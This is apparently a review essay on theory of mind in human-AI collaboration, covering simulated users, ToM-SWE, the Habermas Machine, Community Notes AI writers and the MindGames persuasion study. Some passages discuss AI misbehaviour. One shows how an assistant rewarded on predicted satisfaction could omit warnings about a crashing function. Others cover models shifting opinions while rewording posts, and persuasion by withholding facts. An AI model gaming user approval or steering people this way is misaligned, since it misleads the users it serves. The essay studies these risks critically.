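Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an assistant's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. When they compared the simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, the simulations were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of African American and Indian English. An assistant trained on simulated users may therefore learn to anticipate some people better than others.

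Checks on simulated users can miss serious faults. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) made a simulated user give one assistant more favourable feedback than the others. This changed the assistants' scores and rankings, but four sets of simulator tests all failed to detect the bias.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small model with different simulated users and had 283 people compare the results. People preferred the copy trained with an ordinary model playing the user to the untrained assistant 51% of the time, no better than chance. When the simulator had learned from real users' messages to chatbots, they preferred the trained copy 58% of the time. Making the role-playing model larger did not help in an automated test.

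CToM also used role-playing users, so its gains may shrink or disappear with real people. Its writing results are the most doubtful, because the realistic simulator had its largest advantage in creative writing in the automated test, while the two kinds of simulator produced similar assistants for maths and coding. CollabLLM gives some reason for optimism, since it also trained with a role-playing model and still did better with real writers. The two studies differ in their models, rewards and tasks, so it is unclear why one succeeded where the other didn't.

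### Remembering a user

CToM and CollabLLM start each conversation with no information about the user, so a programmer who always wants tests with new code has to say so every time. *ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds a second model to a coding agent to keep track of such preferences. After each session, the second model summarises what the programmer wanted and how they like to work, then updates an overall profile. The coding agent can consult the profile when a request is unclear.

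The researchers tested the system on 500 coding problems with vague requests. GPT-5 played users with 15 profiles drawn from real developers' sessions. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the coding model, the system solved 59.7% of the problems, compared with 18.1% for the agent alone. Letting the agent search the raw records of past sessions worked less well, and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet it lowered the success rate from 18.7% to 14.4%. The agent seems to have needed the summaries to make use of the information about a user.

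Part of the large gap may come from knowing how to ask each user questions. Some simulated users would answer only one question and might refuse to answer if the agent asked too many. The users knew the full problem, so an agent could get what it needed by choosing its question well. This is a real benefit of a user model, but the size of the benefit depends on how impatient the researchers made the users.

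Seventeen professional developers then used the system in their own work for three weeks. It made 174 suggestions about what they probably wanted, such as adding tests for a new function. The developers accepted 74% as they were and another 12% with changes. Acceptance fell sharply when they gave almost no context in a request, which is when a correct guess would have saved the most explanation. The study had no control group, so it doesn't show that the developers worked faster or wrote better code.

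### If predicted satisfaction were the reward

In CToM, the reward comes from the task, and predicted satisfaction only determines when the assistant stops revising. But most requests have no reference answer or set of tests, so a developer might be tempted to use predicted satisfaction as the reward instead.

If the reward came from the assistant's own prediction of the user's reply, the easiest way to earn it would be to predict a thank-you after every draft. Prediction training would discourage this by penalising predicted thank-yous that never came. The assistant could still earn the reward with accurate predictions, by writing drafts that users accept. In the maths experiment, that would be nearly the same as writing correct drafts, because the simulated user knew the answer, but a person who asks for help with a problem often can't tell whether the answer is right.

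Suppose an assistant has written a function that crashes on empty files. The programmer may complain if the assistant mentions the fault, but may thank it if it presents the function confidently, and only discover the crash the following week. Rewarding the assistant for user satisfaction therefore favours leaving out the warning, and the better it predicts the programmer's replies, the more reliably it will leave the warning out. Training on user approval has the same problem, except that the assistant can now test each draft on an imagined user first.

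User satisfaction also did not always match task success in the *ToM-SWE* tests. With Claude Sonnet 4, simulated users gave a high rating despite a failed task in 21.5% of cases when the agent had a user model, and in 8.8% when it did not. The researchers read 44 of these cases and found that the users were rewarding careful investigation and clear communication and had not been misled. Real users may value those too, but a reward based on the ratings would have counted these failed tasks as successes.

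CToM's actual reward is safer, but it does not suit every user either. It penalises each turn the user has to take, which makes sense for someone who wants a finished program. But a pupil may learn through those turns, as the Taipei trial suggests. A tutor trained with this reward would learn to reach the right answer with as little work from the pupil as possible.

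## How well people read the AI: a study of 667 users

An assistant can be trained to predict its user, but the user also has to predict the assistant: whether it has seen the right file, can do a calculation reliably, or is guessing when it sounds confident. Someone who gets this wrong will leave out information the assistant needs, or accept answers that need checking. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) examined whether people who think about what the AI knows work better with it, an idea taken from research on human teams.

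### Theory of mind in human teams

Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, gave 192 small groups tasks such as solving puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single factor, which the researchers called collective intelligence, explained over 40% of the variation in scores. Collective intelligence correlated only weakly with members' average intelligence (0.15), and somewhat more with their average score on Reading the Mind in the Eyes (0.26), a test in which people choose the word that best describes someone's mental state from a photograph of their eyes.

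The eyes test also predicts how well people work together by text, which is how they mostly communicate with language models. In *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, Engel, Woolley and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 68 groups of four to work face to face or through text chat. Test scores correlated with collective intelligence at 0.53 face to face and 0.55 in text chat, so the test probably measures something broader than reading faces.

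Other researchers have had mixed results. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021), a meta-analysis by Riedl, Woolley and others, found strong support for a single factor in 22 studies. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, object that it included only the team's own studies and omitted other published work, which mostly disagreed with its finding. In their own study of 29 groups, two factors fitted the data better than one, and the eyes test did not significantly predict performance. But with only 29 groups, a correlation had to exceed about 0.37 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed one of 0.26.

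Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025), in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, criticise the eyes test, which partly measures vocabulary. They gave 105 pairs of students a different emotion-recognition test. Contrary to their expectation, scores on it predicted how well the pairs solved problems with one correct answer, with a standardised coefficient of 0.22, compared with 0.33 for intelligence and 0.32 for confidence. Theory of mind therefore seems to help human teams, though on problems like these it matters less than problem-solving ability.

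### Separating two abilities

Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed the ChatBench data, which Chang and colleagues published in 2025. The 667 participants answered questions from a pool of 396 multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. They answered three alone, then nine more with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, chosen at random. They earned ten cents for each correct answer.

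Raw scores would mix up how good people are at the questions, how good they are at using the AI, and how hard their questions happened to be. Item response theory, a method that designers of standardised tests use, estimates ability and difficulty together:

P(right) = σ(θ − β) when working alone, and σ(κ − β − γ) when working with the AI

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. Each person has a solo ability θ and a collaborative ability κ. Each question has a difficulty β, and γ is the change in that difficulty when people have the AI. In an invented example, someone with θ = 0.5 has a 38% chance of correctly answering a question with β = 1 alone. If κ = 1.5 and γ = −0.3, the chance with the AI is 69%.

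Three questions give only a rough estimate of how well one person works alone, so the method pulls uncertain estimates towards the average, and Riedl and Weidmann draw conclusions only about the whole group. A statistical model with separate abilities for working alone and working with the AI predicted unseen answers clearly better than a model with one ability. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.34, but it was 0.64 among participants who had answered six questions alone, which measures solo ability more precisely. Being good at the questions and being good at using the AI therefore probably overlap more than the correlation of 0.34 suggests.

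### What people gained

Working alone, people answered 55.5% of questions correctly, compared with 71% for GPT-4o and 39% for Llama. After adjusting for ability and question difficulty, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. The 32-point gap between the models shrank to about six points when each worked with a person.

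Weaker participants gained the most. Riedl and Weidmann report that the AI narrowed the skill gap by roughly 59%, measured by the variance in ability. The reduction is about 35% when measured by the standard deviation, which is closer to what most people mean by a gap. Part of the reduction comes from the multiple-choice format, since people who already get most questions right have little room to improve.

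The researchers call the gain "synergy", meaning improvement that comes from the joint process and not from either partner alone. People could also improve by copying the answers of an AI that was better than they were. But Llama was worse than the average participant, so its results suggest that much of the gain does not come from copying.

People also improved on questions that the AI, tested alone, got right no more than half the time. The gain was 0.80 on the formula's scale, enough to raise a 50% chance of success to 69%. On questions it got right more often than that, the gain was 1.40, enough to raise a 50% chance to 80%. The AI may still have given some participants the right answer to questions in the first group, so the gains on those questions may not all come from people and AI working out something that neither knew.

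Participants who had to give their own answer before opening the chat provide better evidence against copying. Riedl and Weidmann looked at the 1,395 cases in which either the person or the AI, but not both, was right. They added the share of right answers that people kept to the share of wrong answers that people gave up for the AI's right one. Someone who always copies the AI scores 1 (0 + 1), as does someone who always ignores it (1 + 0) or tosses a coin (½ + ½). The participants scored 1.47, so they had some sense of when to believe the AI over themselves.

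### Advice without conversation

For comparison, Riedl and Weidmann applied a similar analysis to a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues with 1,621 people. Some participants worked alone. The others saw an AI's answer, its confidence and usually an explanation, but could not reply to it. The table shows how many percentage points more or less accurate people with the AI were than people without it.

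| Task | AI's accuracy | Difference when the AI was right | Difference when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging book reviews | 84% | +6.3 | −10.9 |
| Judging beer reviews | 84% | +11.3 | −13.2 |
| Law-school admission questions | 65% | +24.7 | −14.2 |

On all 23 questions the AI got wrong, people who saw its advice did worse than people working alone. They also differed greatly in how much they deferred to it, and on two of the three tasks they differed nearly as much in this as in their judgement.

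Riedl and Weidmann conclude that conversation produces gains that one-way advice does not. That is plausible, since a user who can ask how the AI reached an answer has a chance to find a mistake. But the two datasets also differ in their tasks and AI systems. In addition, everyone in the advice experiment saw a wrong answer on those 23 questions, whereas the chatbot may sometimes have been right on ChatBench's "unsolvable" questions. A cleaner test would give everyone the same questions and the same AI, and let only half of them reply to it.

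### Perspective-taking in prompts

To find out why some people collaborated better, Riedl and Weidmann had GPT-4.1 score each participant's messages from 0 to 5 for signs of theory of mind. Signs included telling the AI what the user already knew ("I'm a beginner in physics"), asking it to justify an answer, and suggesting that it might be wrong. Asking the AI to "answer this question" without including the question counted against a user.

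People with higher scores did better with the AI. The association with solo performance was weaker and could be zero. The difference between the two associations was 0.65, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 1.26, though the interval includes zero under some other reasonable starting assumptions. The original score also counted politeness, such as saying hello. A stricter score that counted only reasoning about what the AI knew or could do gave a larger difference of 1.53, with an interval from 0.48 to 2.57, so politeness doesn't explain the result.

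The relationship is still modest. The original score had a correlation of 0.22 with the part of collaborative ability that is unrelated to solo ability, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that part. People also found the trait hard to judge. When 32 raters scored 120 of the conversations, any two of them agreed very little, although their averages were fairly consistent and agreed moderately with GPT-4.1's scores.

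Higher-scoring messages also received better replies from the AI, whereas a user's solo ability made no difference. The link held even when the researchers compared each message with its writer's own average, so lasting differences between people, such as experience with chatbots, can't fully explain it. But someone may write more carefully about a question that interests them. A clear, complete message also gets a better reply whether or not its writer thought about what the AI knew. And GPT-4.1 rated both the messages and the replies, so its biases may have influenced both ratings.

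Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge that their result is a correlation. Researchers could test for a cause by asking randomly chosen users to write down, before they start, what the AI probably doesn't know. Harootonian and colleagues did something similar with human teachers, who taught better after marking what the learner was unlikely to know.

### Whether only the person adapts

Riedl and Weidmann also suggest that people adapt to the AI but current models do not adapt to people. They reason that an AI that adjusted to each user would help particular people more on particular questions. They found no such pattern. Each person's gain was roughly the same for easy and hard questions, and the remaining variation looked like noise.

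This is weak evidence about the AI. A chatbot that adapted equally well to everyone would raise everyone's score without producing this kind of pattern. The test could also have missed small effects, because it could reliably detect only patterns at least 16% as large as the overall variation in people's gains. The study also did not vary how much the AI adapted.

Other research better supports the weaker claim that models often fail to act on what they can infer, as Ruan and colleagues found with coding agents. In *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026), Claude scheduled meetings for people who each had different information. It identified everyone's beliefs correctly but made the best plan given those beliefs in only 67.9% of cases.

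Exam questions may also be a poor test of whether the AI adapts to the user, because they leave it little to infer about the user, as the ChatBench results of Gong and colleagues suggested. For the same reason, taking the AI's perspective may help users more or less in ordinary work than it did here. Riedl and Weidmann expect stronger models to make collaborative skill more valuable, because the skill helped most on questions the AI tended to get right. But if a model always answers an exam question correctly, the user only has to paste it in. Their prediction is more convincing for work in which the user knows things the model doesn't, such as what a client has already rejected.

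### Mutual theory of mind

*Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) defines "mutual theory of mind" as a person and an AI each holding a theory of the other's mind and revising it in response to feedback. The description in *Expedient Assistance and Consequential Misunderstanding* (2024) also includes the person's idea of what the AI knows about them and the AI's representation of what the person believes about it.

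Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether she can end her lease early, not realising that the lease failed to upload. A chatbot that models only the tenant may recognise that she is worried and sympathetically describe typical notice periods. She will probably assume that it has read her lease. A chatbot that also models what she believes about it would notice the mistake and tell her that it can't see the document.

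Experiments on shared tasks have mostly varied the AI rather than the people working with it. In *DPMT* (2025), people and an AI agent cooked together in a computer game. Without its theory-of-mind module, the agent repeated work, blocked the person's path and let dishes overcook. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) reports a pilot in which people needed an average of 5.2 steps to finish a task with a robot that inferred their goal, and 6.4 with one that didn't. These results suggest that modelling the partner helps when the partner's goal is hidden. But people in the cooking experiment had to follow a fixed strategy, so they could not adapt to the agent as real partners would.

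*Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) studied people and an agent driven by a language model, who could adapt to each other as they worked on a shared task in real time. The agent's theory-of-mind module made people feel better understood but did not significantly improve the team's performance. Teams did worse when the person and the agent could both send messages, which takes time in a fast task.

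*When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (2025) argues that collaboration does not require the AI to have theory of mind, and that pretending the AI has it may get in the way. On this view, what matters is how the system changes people's behaviour and the results of their joint work. The argument usefully challenges the practice of scoring models on Sally-Anne stories, but it doesn't show that modelling the user is unnecessary. A system needs some estimate of what a user believes to correct her.

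### False pictures of what an AI knows

People are used to judging knowledge from speech. Someone who explains tenancy law fluently has usually studied it, and someone who responds to the details of a problem has usually understood it. These cues are much less reliable with language models, because a model can write as fluently about a document it has never seen as about one it has read. Better ToM-like ability may make the problem worse, since a reply that correctly identifies the tenant's worry gives her another reason to think the chatbot knows her situation.

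*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Colombatto and Fleming in which most of a representative sample of Americans attributed some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT, and frequent users tended to attribute more. In an experiment with 604 people, *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) compared short videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, and found that the companion video changed which mental capacities people attributed to the models. A chatbot's humanlike manner can encourage people to believe that it has feelings, and it can also encourage the separate belief that it has read a lease.

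Users are sometimes slow to correct a false picture of an AI. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025) observed students using AI for data science who were confused about what to ask and what the model could see. Some needed more than five repeated failures to realise that they had to change their picture of the system. Other users test the AI. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), some people let an AI partner take moves with an obvious answer to see how competent it was. This test can expose a bad partner with little effort, but passing it reveals little about how the AI handles hard moves.

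### Learning where an AI fails

Practice can improve people's judgement of an AI, at least when they see the consequences of trusting it. Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, gave 45 people spoken French passages with English machine translations. For each passage, participants chose which sentences to send to a professional translator. A separate program then tried to answer a question using the resulting text. A right answer earned up to 12 points, with a deduction for each sentence sent. Participants lost six points if they had not sent the sentence that caused a wrong answer. The best strategy was therefore to predict exactly where the translation had failed.

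Over 16 passages, people with intermediate or fluent French got better at this, though some of the improvement may come from getting used to the game. Those with only basic French did not improve, and tended to request more professional translations to be safe. People responded most to English that was visibly incomplete or odd. Fluent mistakes are harder to catch, and fluent chatbots are hard to judge for the same reason. People had most trouble noticing that the system was less reliable on some topics, such as sport, than on others, such as science.

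Han and colleagues also tried two kinds of help, with 15 people in each group. A transcript of what the system had heard helped people understand where its errors came from. Highlighting the likely errors raised accuracy, but people came to rely on the highlights and learned less about the system. The program that made the highlights also had a correct version of the text, which an ordinary user's software would not have.

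*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that the AI should do this teaching, by modelling what the user believes about it and helping to correct those beliefs. The translation experiment suggests that this will work only if the AI explains its mistakes. A warning such as "this sentence may be wrong" solves the immediate problem, but an explanation such as "I misheard the name of the team" also helps the user predict the next mistake.

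## An AI mediator that predicts what each person would endorse

An AI can also help people communicate with each other. A mediator for five people who disagree about immigration has to model each person's views, because a statement that satisfies one may annoy another. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built a mediator that predicts how each member of a group would rank a set of draft statements. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

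### Drafting, ranking and criticism

Each member of a small group writes a private paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model, fine-tuned on statements that earlier groups had rated highly, drafts 16 statements for the whole group. A second, much smaller model uses each person's paragraph to predict how that person would rank the drafts. A voting rule then combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner.

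The system normally runs this process several times, so the participants get several winning drafts to rank for themselves. They criticise their favourite in writing, the system writes revised statements that take the criticisms into account, and the group votes again.

The second model learned from the rankings of earlier participants. It gives each statement a score r for each person, and the difference between two scores determines how likely that person is to prefer one statement to the other:

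P(prefers A to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ again turns any number into a probability

In this invented example, Asha wants to lower the voting age, Ben opposes it, and Chloe is cautiously in favour. The model has drafted three statements:

- A: lower the voting age to 16 for all elections
- B: try votes at 16 in local elections first
- C: keep the voting age at 18 and teach more civics in schools

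| Person | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Predicted ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 2 | 1 | −1 | A, B, C |
| Ben | −2 | 0 | 1 | C, B, A |
| Chloe | 1 | 2 | 0 | B, A, C |

Each statement is one person's first choice, so counting first choices gives a tie. Comparing the statements in pairs makes B the winner, because it beats A by two votes to one (Ben and Chloe) and C by two to one (Asha and Chloe). In some groups, the pairwise results form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, handles such cycles by comparing chains of victories and judging each chain by its narrowest victory. The method also prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.

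The result depends on predicting Chloe's preference correctly. Her scores for A and B differ by 1, which leaves a 27% chance that she actually prefers A, in which case A should win.

### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the UK. To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators received training and a bonus for each statement that the group preferred. Participants preferred the system's statement over the human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were not professionals, and this comparison left out the round of criticism.

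The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly when the analysis adjusted for length. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative, but did not rate them significantly higher or lower for summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

Criticism improved the statements. In three further sets of groups, participants chose the revised statement over the original 64 to 68% of the time. In another experiment, people preferred revisions based on their criticisms to new statements generated without them, which suggests they did not prefer the revisions just because they came later.

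The researchers also measured agreement as the percentage of a group on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other, so a group split four to one scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, and in the first set of groups the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change among 372 people who only read and rated each other's opinions. But groups also seemed to converge after rounds in which the human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come from mediation in general rather than from the AI specifically.

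To measure how much weight the statements gave to minority views, the researchers converted the opinions and statements into numerical representations and placed them on a line from disagreement to agreement. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. The weight of their opinions rose from 0.29 in the first statements to 0.36 in the revised ones, probably because members of the minority had more to criticise. People's own views still moved more often towards the majority, which grew in 29 to 32% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20 to 26%.

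The predictions seem to matter. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simulated election contributed more to endorsement than any other part of the system. A successor built for Community Notes provides similar evidence. On Community Notes, volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts on the social network X, which shows the notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. In *Supernotes*, De, Baxter and colleagues (2024) had a language model combine existing notes into 100 drafts, predicted how a random jury of raters would judge each one, and kept the best. Participants preferred the result to the best existing note 75.2% of the time, and 61.5% of the time they found it more helpful than a draft made without this selection step.

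### Endorsement and reasons

The predicted rankings are a user model, because they estimate what each person would accept. But a system can predict what people will accept without modeling their reasons. Suppose Ben opposes letting 16-year-olds vote because he thinks teenagers know too little about politics, while Dev opposes it because he thinks parents would tell their children how to vote. Both rank the three statements C, B, A. A proposal to let 16-year-olds vote after a civics course might win over Ben, but it wouldn't address Dev's objection.

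The Habermas Machine could tell them apart, since most participants gave reasons in their paragraphs. But its second model was trained to predict people's rankings and quality ratings, and the reported results do not show whether it used the reasons. *Supernotes* predicted ratings fairly well with no record of anyone's reasons. It described each rater by two numbers, one for their viewpoint and one for how readily they rated notes helpful, and its simulated jury identified the most helpful existing note 70% of the time, about twice as often as guessing would. Predicting ratings this way resembles what Moore and colleagues call associative understanding.

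*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) used proposals from the programmes of the Brazilian politicians Lula and Bolsonaro. In 21 of 24 comparisons, fine-tuned models were more accurate than a rule based on political orientation at predicting which of two proposals a person would choose.

Language models without such training are poor at predicting endorsement. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), people wrote an opinion and then rated a summary of other people's opinions. Correlations between their ratings and those predicted by general-purpose models never exceeded 0.4. A small model trained on people's ratings reached about 0.48, so its predictions were still quite inaccurate.

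The round of criticism partly makes up for this by letting everyone explain what the draft got wrong. Ben can write that he is worried about ignorance, and the next drafts can include the civics course. The Habermas Machine still doesn't work out what to ask each person, which planning theory of mind would require.

### Rewording messages and calming disputes

An AI can also help people word individual messages, as Street expected in the example of a model that advises a co-author to soften a comment. In *AI Chat Assistants can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics* (2023), Argyle and colleagues had political opponents chat in pairs. In some pairs, GPT-3 intercepted one partner's messages at every other turn and suggested ways to rephrase them without changing their content. The writer chose which version to send. The researchers predicted that people in these chats would feel better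 understood and acknowledge the other side's perspective more readily, without changing their minds about policy. The review *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) reports that the intervention increased civility and mutual understanding.

People can feel understood in such a chat without the AI having understood anyone. The assistant could improve a conversation by making messages more polite, which takes much less insight than predicting what a particular opponent would accept.

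*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) tested an AI that intervened about seven times per dispute. On average, the score for negative emotion people expressed fell from 0.24 before its messages to 0.18 after them. Human mediators' messages had no significant effect on negative emotion. Disputes ended without a deal 47.3% of the time with the AI, 54.2% with no mediator and 58.0% with a human, but with only 50 to 59 disputes per condition, differences of that size could easily arise by chance. Calmer messages are also not direct evidence that people felt understood.

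### Agreeable statements and true ones

A system that picks the statements people are most likely to endorse may favour vague statements over useful ones, and may pass over true claims that are unpopular for false ones that are popular. Tessler and colleagues found that the statements were informative for groups of five, but they acknowledge in their 2026 paper that larger groups might get short, bland ones.

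Habermolt, a public website on which AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users, provides some evidence of vagueness. The agents write candidate statements and rank them, and the Schulze method picks the winner. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) compared this with nine other methods on ten questions, using two language models as judges. The judges rated the website's statements the most representative, but gave them only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them. Simply prompting a model to be specific raised those scores to 3.9 and 2.9. One judge found the specific statements much less representative than the website's and the other found them only slightly less representative, so it is unclear how much agreement is lost by making a statement more concrete.

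The Habermas Machine does not check facts, so if everyone in a group believes the same false claim about immigration, a statement that repeats it may win. Tessler and colleagues reply that citizens' assemblies face the same risk and reduce it by hearing from experts, which a mediated group could also do.

Some critics object to making agreement the goal. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organised around consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can also record disagreements, and that participants may endorse it as a fair account without sharing every view in it. This is a good answer only if the system produces such statements when a group remains divided.

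### Predictions in place of people

In the Habermas Machine experiments, predictions only decided which drafts people saw. The participants still wrote their own opinions and critiques, and voted. In Habermolt, by contrast, an agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and can then join deliberations on new topics while the user is away.

Users can correct anything their agent has written, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by the site had revised one. The rest may have been satisfied or may never have looked. The agents also did not seem to express very individual views. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote from their notes began with the same words. Across the site, opinions written from notes were more alike than those written after an interview on the topic, and longer notes did not make them more distinctive.

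Community Notes now uses AI on a large scale but still lets people decide which notes are shown. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI writer that drafts several notes, submits those it predicts people will find helpful, and deletes notes that are doing badly. In June 2026, it produced 52% of the notes that X showed to users while taking up 22% of the volunteers' ratings. Miller and colleagues work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, but the rating data and the writer's code are public.

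X also tried an approach closer to the Habermas Machine's, in which an AI drafts a note and revises it using volunteers' suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, found that feedback made these notes more helpful, especially when it challenged the draft's main claim. But the notes reached users less often than notes written by people alone or AI alone, partly because too few people rated them. They also tended to cover posts that attracted no other notes, which may have been harder cases. Criticism can correct an AI's draft outside the laboratory too, but only if enough people give it.

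### Who controls the mediator

A mediator can influence a whole group with one statement, while a persuasive chatbot has to persuade people one at a time. Even an AI that is only supposed to improve someone's writing can change what the person is saying. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to draft or polish social media posts while preserving their meaning. The models shifted the opinions expressed on most topics. Gemma 3 12B, for example, made posts more favourable to feminism and less favourable to atheism. In the researchers' mathematical model of a social network, small shifts like these added up to a larger change in average opinion, though nobody has observed this in a real network.

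The company that runs a system can also introduce bias, intentionally or not, through the instructions it gives the system. Tsirtsis and colleagues reproduced X's "Explain this post" feature and found that Grok, the AI behind it, supported pro-life posts about abortion more often than pro-choice ones. They traced the difference to a single guideline from X.

Tessler and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people who were demographically representative of the UK. On five of nine questions, opinions tended to move in the same direction across groups. For instance, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Groups whose statements leaned further towards one side did not move significantly further in that direction, which is some evidence against steering by the AI. But the test could have missed a small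 effect, and it provides little evidence about what would happen if an operator wanted to steer opinions.

Participants can also try to steer the result. If the system added up scores, Asha could make A win by writing so passionately that her score for A rose from 2 to 5. With rankings, this wouldn't help because A is already her first choice. But she could pretend to prefer C to B. Each statement would then beat one rival and lose to the other, so A could win the tie, but so could C, her last choice.

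An easier method for an operator is to control the drafts. If the model never writes B, A beats C by two votes to one, even though the votes are counted fairly. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) raises this problem and proposes building fairness into how the statement is written. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, instead judge a statement against all the statements that a model could have written. Their standard, the proportional veto core, gives each group of people blocking power in proportion to its size. Roughly, 30% of the population can block a statement if they all prefer more than 70% of the possible alternatives to it. They have tested their method on artificial preferences but not yet on real groups.

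In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues suggest letting people see and correct the system's predictions about them. Chloe could then correct the predicted order of A and B before the vote. But she could not tell from the ranking that the model had left out a statement she would have liked better.

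## Persuasion with and without knowledge of the other person

A mediator predicts which statements people will accept, and a persuader could use the same kind of prediction to change what people think. Many people therefore fear that a model that understands its users well will be able to talk them into things. Moore and colleagues tested whether persuasion depends on this kind of understanding. In their game, MindGames, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. OpenAI's o3 model was bad at finding out what its target thought but still good at changing people's minds.

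### Why telling everything fails

Each of the three proposals raises, lowers or has no effect on three things, which in a game about AI policy are the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target doesn't know four of them. The target also likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each of the three things.

In the paper's example, the persuader wants proposal A and the target starts out preferring C. The target likes safety, speed and trust, but doesn't know that A and B speed up development, that B also raises trust, or that C makes models less safe. The table scores each proposal as the target sees it, adding a point for each effect the target likes and subtracting a point for each effect the target dislikes. The starting scores are invented to fit the example.

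| What the target has learned | A | B | C | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A speeds up development | 1 | 0 | 1 | C (in a tie, it keeps its earlier choice) |
| C also makes models less safe | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| B also speeds up development and raises trust | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

If the persuader tells the target everything, the target chooses B. To get the target to choose A, the persuader has to reveal two facts and withhold the two that favour B. Which facts to reveal depends on what the target wants. In the example from an earlier version of the study, *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), the target dislikes fast development, so the persuader needs to reveal that A would slow it down.

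Guessing rarely works. If a persuader reveals n facts at random, possibly repeating some, the chance of winning is

P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts. The part in square brackets is the chance that the revealed facts then include both useful ones. Each extra fact makes the persuader more likely to mention both useful facts, but also more likely to mention one that favours B. The chance of winning is highest, at 7.5%, when the persuader reveals six facts.

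In half of the experiment, the persuader could see what the target knew and wanted. In the other half, this information was hidden and the persuader had to ask for it, which required planning theory of mind.

### o3 against human persuaders

The researchers ran three experiments. In the first, the target was a "rational bot", a program that always chose the proposal with the highest score. It answered questions about its information and preferences, but volunteered nothing and ignored rhetoric. In the second, the targets were people who received a set of values and a bonus for choosing according to them. In the third, people acted on their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal.

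| Target | Target's knowledge and values | o3 | Human persuaders | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | Hidden | 6% | 29% | Yes |
| Rational bot | Shown | 65% | 22% | Yes |
| People playing a role | Hidden | 51% | 34% | No |
| People playing a role | Shown | 66% | 35% | Yes |
| People with their own views | Hidden | 43% | 37% | No |
| People with their own views | Shown | 94% | 54% | Yes |

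o3's 6% against the bot was no better than chance. It tended to argue first and ask later. In one game, it opened by saying that its proposal would speed up progress and raise public trust. It first asked about the bot's values in its fourth message, and learned that the bot disliked both. On average, o3 asked 4.7 questions and revealed 5.3 facts per hidden game, while human persuaders asked 6.1 questions and revealed 2.5 facts.

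Many people also found the game hard, though success varied from never persuading the bot to persuading it every time. Seeing the bot's knowledge and values did not significantly change people's success rate, but it made a very large difference to o3's. The 2025 version of the study found the same pattern with an older model, o1-preview, which won 78% of games when it could see this information and did no better than chance when it couldn't.

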